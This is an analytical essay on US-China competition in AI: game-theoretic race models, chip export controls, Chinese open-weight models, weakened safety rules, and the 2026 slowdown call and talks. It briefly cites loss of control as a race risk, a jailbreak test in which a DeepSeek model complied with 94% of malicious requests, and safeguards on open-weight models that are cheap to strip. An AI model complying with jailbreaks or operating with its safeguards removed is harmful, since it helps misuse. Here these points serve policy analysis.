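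- **War.** If a rival's project threatens a country's survival, that country has a reason to attack the data centers before the project is complete.
- **Loss of control.** An advantage is decisive only if capabilities jump too quickly for others to catch up or intervene. The same jump leaves very little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
- **Concentrated power.** A system that can defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who control it enormous power at home, which could end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

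A country could avoid the first danger if its rival did not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. It could also try to keep the project secret, which is difficult with huge data centers. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the country would have no lead that gave it time to work on safety. Spying by the rival creates a similar problem, because it can erase the country's lead if it succeeds and gives the rival more reason to attack if it fails.

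Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets these illustrative payoffs:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 2 | 1 |

A state does better by racing only if the other state races. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same, so inspections would not have to be perfect. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

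The payoff of 2 for racing alone is the most doubtful number. A government confident that it could control superintelligence and avoid a war might value that outcome at 15, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma like the one over subsidies. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against people who accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and who also take loss of control seriously. It is weaker if the benefits of AI spread gradually, because the winner gains less and the rival has less reason to attack.

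Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI. This assumption is harder to make now, since the leading developers are commercial companies that use chips both to train new models and to serve customers. Katzke and Futerman also note that monitoring would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence with much less computing power or spread the training over many sites.

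### When a larger disaster does not deter

The two-state model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a darker conclusion. A state that deploys AGI first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise both states lose *D*. The leader and the follower therefore expect

leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

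follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

Both states lose the same amount, *D*, in a disaster, so the loss cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But leading has a positive expected value only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). The "suicide region" lies between these two thresholds.

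Suppose that deployment costs 1, the system is 80% likely to be safe, a disaster costs each state 20, and the follower gets nothing. The thresholds are then 1.25 and 6.25. If the prize is worth 4, the leader expects to lose 1.8 and the follower expects to lose 4, so both states would rather lead than follow. Doubling the cost of a disaster raises the upper threshold to 11.25 but leaves the lower one at 1.25.

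The race gets worse when each state believes it is more careful than its rival. If each thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, it would deploy even a system worth nothing, just to prevent the rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous.

The result assumes that a state that waits gets the follower's payoff, because its rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. If the rival might also wait, restraint can prevent the disaster. With the numbers above and a value of zero for neither deploying, a state does better by waiting if it thinks there is more than a 55% chance that its rival will wait too. If the loss from a disaster is 40 instead of 20, a chance above 28% is enough. A larger disaster then does deter deployment, as in Katzke and Futerman's argument. The paper itself cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which states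 can settle into cooperation before a race begins if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. The suicide region therefore describes a race in which trust has already broken down, and isn't evidence that trust must break down.

Sharing the benefits of winning also reduces the danger. In the same example, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets about 44% of the benefits. The paper proposes a treaty to share the profits, but trade could provide part of the follower's share. This is another reason to expect closed markets to make a race more dangerous.

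### The case for a wide national lead

Supporters of export controls reply that a close race is the most dangerous kind, so slowing the rival down makes everyone safer. Anthropic makes this argument in its 2028 paper. It expects developers in a close race to release models faster and with fewer precautions, and governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It argues that a large lead would give democracies time to set rules and a stronger position in safety talks with China.

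Computing power is central to the argument because a developer with more chips can also run more experiments and find more efficient methods. Chinese developers can partly offset their chip shortage with clever engineering, but Anthropic thinks they have stayed close mainly by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training on the answers of American models. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and that stopping these practices could extend the lead to 12–24 months by 2028.

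It also argues that the followers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. If the followers' models are that much easier to misuse, export controls have a benefit even if the leaders do not slow down.

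Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because the measures it proposes would hold back its Chinese competitors. Its argument is still consistent with several models. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a clear lead lets the leader be careful. In the preemption model, a state no longer needs to rush if it can verify that its rival is far behind.

It is less certain that the follower will hold back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a follower that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap between leader and follower reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. Export controls make the follower less capable, which favors restraint, but they may also make it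 more hostile. The preemption model also predicts that a follower may deploy an unsafe system in desperation when it sees that the leader is about to finish.

### How long the lead has to be

A lead improves safety only if the leader gives it up to do more safety work. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China and both countries can move at the same speed. The United States can stop for a year or work at half speed for two years. Either way, it gains 12 months for extra safety work before China catches up. In Gan's baseline, that would cut the later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. A seven-month lead, the average in Epoch AI's data, would cut it to 55%, and a two-year lead would cut it to 13%. These figures leave out the added danger of spending longer at each level.

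In the scenario that Anthropic hopes for, the American lead is still growing in 2028. A country cannot keep extending its lead while using it to slow down, though it could use part of it. Competition between American companies makes a slowdown harder. If America is 18 months ahead of China but two American companies are only a month apart, the leading company cannot pause for more than a month without falling behind the other. America can use its lead for safety only if a common rule binds all American developers.

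The case for export controls depends on a lead of perhaps a year or more that survives theft and copying, and on a government willing to make its own companies use that lead. It also depends on the most dangerous systems arriving before China can replace the chips it can no longer buy. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and that timing would favor controls even if they help Chinese chipmakers in the 2030s. If those systems take ten years longer, controls could leave the United States facing a rival with its own chips and fewer reasons to cooperate.

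Opponents of a race have to assume that the lead will be too short or too insecure to use. Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to steal a lead or attack before that lead becomes decisive. In the preemption model, the rival is close enough to deploy almost immediately. If the rival were verifiably two years behind and unwilling to start a war, both arguments would be much weaker until it began to catch up.

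## What national AI policies have done to the race so far

If subsidies and closed markets intensify a race between states, the record should show countries developing AI faster in response to each other's measures, and weakening or delaying safety rules because of a foreign rival. By December 2026 there was plenty of evidence about speed, most of it on chips, and much less about safety.

### American chip controls and their reversals

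The United States has been tightening its controls on advanced chips for China since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The policy has changed direction several times:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US broadly restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China |
| 2023 | The US closes a loophole that had let Nvidia sell China the H800, a chip with slower connections to other chips |
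| April 2025 | The US halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market |
| July 2025 | The US lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | The US begins to review H200 exports case by case, and China provisionally lets three companies buy more than 400,000 |
| August 2026 | China admits the first small batches of H200s |
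| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries |

The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip when Trump made his decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that it is about six times as powerful as the H20. In eight months, the government went from blocking the H20 to taking a share of the revenue from the H200, which makes it hard to treat "the controls" as a single policy with a single effect.

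Export controls have held back China's computing power. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably produced about 100 times as many (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He attributed much of this lead to controls on manufacturing equipment, which bar China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. Anthropic benefits from such controls, but Chhabra's figures come partly from government officials' testimony.

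The gap in models, about seven months on average, is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Smuggling explains some of the difference. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited unconfirmed estimates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, including about 10,000 H100s that it could not have bought legally in China. He didn't expect controls to stop purchases of that size, but he did expect them to stop purchases of a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and be hard to hide.

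Chinese developers also learn from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Chip controls don't stop this, and they give Chinese developers more reason to do it.

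A third way around the controls is to rent chips in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The November 2026 rule requires a license for chips going to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 on that measure, so a Chinese company can rent about 760 of them before the rule applies, compared with the roughly 32,000 needed to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

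The rule can also apply to chips that data centers already own, if they start renting them to Chinese companies. The rule came four years after the first broad controls, so for most of that time Chinese developers could legally rent many of the chips they could not buy. Its effect on the capability gap will take months to appear.

### How China closed its own market

After December 2025, China's own government did more than Washington to keep the H200 out of China. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May 11, the US Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with ties to China, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report summarized in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*. But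 in July an American official still called the shipments "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

Chinese officials were encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", in the words of CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. In August they let ByteDance and Tencent import about 10,000 H200s each, roughly 2% of the number Washington had approved for all buyers. Chinese companies could use more H200s outside the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's American allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay abroad.

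In early November, about 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to *美中審批卡關 輝達推動H200晶片銷中相關時間軸* (2026), a timeline of the dispute by the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. If all of them were H200s, they would have about as much computing power as all the chips that SpaceXAI, the fifth-largest American developer, was using at the end of 2025.

Keeping these chips out slowed China's developers in the short run. Most of them still depend on Nvidia chips for training, although they increasingly use Chinese ones to run finished models. Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, attributes the August easing to the government's wish to help its leading developers keep training advanced models, so Beijing evidently thought the restrictions were slowing China down.

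The long-run effect could be the opposite, since the closed market gives Chinese chipmakers customers. The research firm TrendForce expects them to supply 50% of China's AI chips in 2026, CSIS reports. That share is a poor measure of their progress, because it also rises when imports fall. If China bought a million foreign chips and 500,000 domestic ones, then halved its imports, the domestic share would rise from 33% to 50% with no increase in domestic production.

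China also pays for new factories. State funding for older types of chip has exceeded $150 billion, according to the legislative news site Legis1, which cites the Congressional Research Service. In 2022, the United States passed the CHIPS Act, which provides about $53 billion for domestic chip production and research. These sums are consistent with the two governments matching each other's subsidies, but both also wanted secure supplies of chips for cars and weapons.

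### Chinese models in the American market

China has been much more open with its models than with its market for chips. American companies can download its open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, open-weight models received 60% of American traffic in August 2026, measured in tokens (pieces of text). Most of those models were Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, but its figures leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

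This trade caused alarm in Washington, although in theory it should calm a race. On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that state investment funds and subsidized computing were helping Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. China's State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Some new licenses already required large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

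The committees fear a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison is imperfect because a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it even if Beijing cuts off access to later versions.

The committees' strongest evidence on safety is about hacking. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees conclude that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. But five months is only slightly less than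 six, and the more important change is that the capabilities now spreading are dangerous.

Uren finds the committees "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks to companies that use these models. The companies the committees questioned already took precautions. DoorDash, for example, treated the models' outputs as untrusted. Uren thinks the greater danger is that American developers lose the market because they cannot match the price.

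*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the committees' 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and start a national program to build American open-weight models. These measures would partly close the market and subsidize domestic models, both in response to a rival's subsidy. The program might reduce dependence on China, but it would also release more capable models that nobody could recall.

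An order that became public in October already bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, and the coding company Cursor told the committees that it might phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the competing Grok models, so a phase-out would not be clear evidence of political pressure.

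### Safety rules and the foreign rival

The US government has cited competition as a reason for several decisions to weaken or avoid AI rules. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The July 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, directed agencies to remove rules that held back AI and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend federal money. In December 2025 Trump signed another order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that the country was in a race with adversaries and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

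Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of American AI legislation had argued China would get ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He agreed, although he wanted such rules himself.

The argument about losing to China does not always succeed. In July 2025, supporters of a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years also used it, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. The action plan included some safety work, such as testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research on how to understand and control AI. The same administration later used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Rivalry with China can therefore also make a government stricter, at least about dangers it sees as threats from abroad.

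Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to pass a security review, with particular attention to political content. The final rules were milder than the first draft and put more emphasis on developing the industry. This suggests that economic goals softened the rules, but the government did not publicly attribute the change to competition with a foreign rival. Chinese developers also publish few safety tests, but this could reflect secrecy, a lack of money or a lack of interest, so it is not good evidence that the race has weakened safety.

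Europe subsidizes AI without closing its market. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large computing centers for training advanced models. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven centers for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's report on a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin. Four large American technology companies expected to spend about 20 times as much in 2026 alone. The gigafactories are still plans, so they cannot yet have affected how fast anyone develops AI.

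The EU has also retreated on some rules. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. In November of that year it proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. Its main stated reason was that the technical standards were not ready, though worries about falling behind the United States and China were part of the background. The duties on developers of the most advanced models stayed in place.

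### Two governments answer the call for pacing

In an essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down, and other leading developers agreed with him. This was an unusually direct test of the claim about national rivalry. Trump refused, citing China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He added that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way. A day later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, warning that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

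Trump had other reasons to refuse an AI slowdown. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", and someone who sees no danger would refuse to slow down even without a rival.

Trump's adviser David Sacks had once warned that "every month counts" in the race, but he replied that the developers should go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening. He objected to their asking anyone else for permission and suspected they were worried about lawsuits. If a delay of a few months would hand victory to China, he should have opposed a voluntary slowdown as strongly as a compulsory one.

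China's replies were equally hostile. Its foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI and warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). China Daily compared the proposal to a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

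Amodei's essay calling for an AI slowdown also urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips" or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei said a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it (The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*). This is the strongest of the Chinese objections, because a government that expects chip controls to continue during a slowdown has little reason to agree to one that would keep it behind.

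These reactions are what one would expect if export controls increase hostility, but they do not prove it, since Chinese state media might have attacked any American plan to limit AI.

The episode also bears on the argument that a national lead gives a country time to make AI safe. In his 2025 interview, Amodei had hoped that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead for this. By September 2026 Trump believed that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", but he wanted to protect that lead rather than use it for a slowdown. His estimate may have been too high, but the argument depends on the leader's own belief.

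### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Two weeks after the essay, at their Washington summit in late September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a separate AI dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

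A communication channel between the United States and China would be useful even if neither country slowed down. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, the victim might take it for a deliberate attack. But the two governments first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers when the other side calls, questions an investor raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve such talks, although Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely.

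Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After meeting Xi there in November, Trump said they both wanted at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian news article citing Reuters.

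The talks continued as the chip dispute worsened. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the United States announced its rule on remote access just before the Shenzhen summit, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Closing markets therefore did not prevent contact on safety. In early 2025, when American controls were in some ways looser, Chinese officials showed little interest in safety, as Amodei understood it. More capable models and the summer's hacking incidents are more likely causes of their new interest than trade policy.

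### The vaccine race of 2020

The race to develop a COVID-19 vaccine shows how differently governments and companies can respond to the same pressure. On August 11, 2020, Russia became the first country to approve a vaccine for general use. It had tested the vaccine on only 76 volunteers and had not yet run the large trial that would show whether the vaccine worked. Russia named it Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite that reached space before any American one. China had already approved a vaccine for its military in June, also before large trials.

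Four weeks after Russia's approval, the chief executives of nine competing makers (AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi) signed a joint pledge to ask for approval only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They were responding more to fears that Trump would push for an approval before the November election than to Russia. In October, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked makers to follow at least half of a trial's participants for two months after the last dose, although the White House had resisted the requirement. The agency authorized the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 11, after a trial with about 44,000 people.

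The American government spent more than $10 billion to speed up vaccine development. Much of it paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would succeed. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers lost money, but no patient received an unsafe product. A subsidy can therefore increase speed without reducing safety, depending on which step it pays for. An AI subsidy would work the same way if it paid for data centers while developers still had to pass the same safety tests as before.

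Russia's early approval of its vaccine turned out well medically. In February 2021 the vaccine's developers reported in The Lancet that it was 91.6% effective. But the approval had still exposed people to an unmeasured risk, and it did little to raise public confidence. In a Levada Center survey that month, 62% of Russians did not want the vaccine, though many of them had other reasons for distrust.

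The race between states was real, with large subsidies and governments competing for doses, yet the companies kept to the higher standard. Their situation made that easier in several ways:

- An independent regulator already demanded large trials, so a company that broke the pledge would probably not have received American approval anyway.
- Everyone agreed on what a convincing test was. AI has no test for loss of control that experts trust as much as they trust a large clinical trial.
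- Several makers could succeed, because the world needed billions of doses. Being second was still very profitable.
- The people who took the vaccine bore most of the risk and could refuse it.

The pledge also set no common date and didn't limit how fast companies could move, so it resembled a conditional safety standard more than a cartel. Any company could still win by finishing its trial first. The pledge is a promising model for AI developers, but only once they have a test good enough to justify waiting for the results.

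### Whether closure causes rivalry or follows from it

Two governments that distrust each other would probably close their markets, subsidize their own companies and resist a slowdown even if none of these measures affected the others. The American and Chinese measures occur together, but that does not show that each one causes the next or that closure makes the race worse.

China's big chip programs predate the American controls, so the controls cannot have started its drive for self-sufficiency, though they could have strengthened it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that strict controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei, which is plausible, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. CSIS finds that Chinese companies are replacing foreign suppliers even for older chips, and attributes this to fear of future controls, pressure from the Chinese government, and improvements in Chinese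 products. Only the first is a result of other countries' policies, and nobody has measured how much of the change it explains.

Official explanations for weak safety rules are also hard to interpret. A politician who dislikes regulation may cite the rivalry with China because it is a respectable argument. If the rivalry disappeared, the same politician might cite jobs or the cost to small businesses.

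The relaxation of the H200 controls is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether American controls were the main reason for China's closed market. If they were, the market should have opened when Washington offered to sell a much better chip. Instead, China kept most of the chips out for eight months, then admitted a few when its own developers needed them. This suggests that American controls were no longer the main cause by 2026, even if they had been earlier. A company that spends years adapting its software to Chinese chips does not switch back because of one license, particularly after the United States reversed its H20 policy twice in 2025. A government may find it much easier to push a rival towards self-sufficiency than to persuade the rival to become dependent again.
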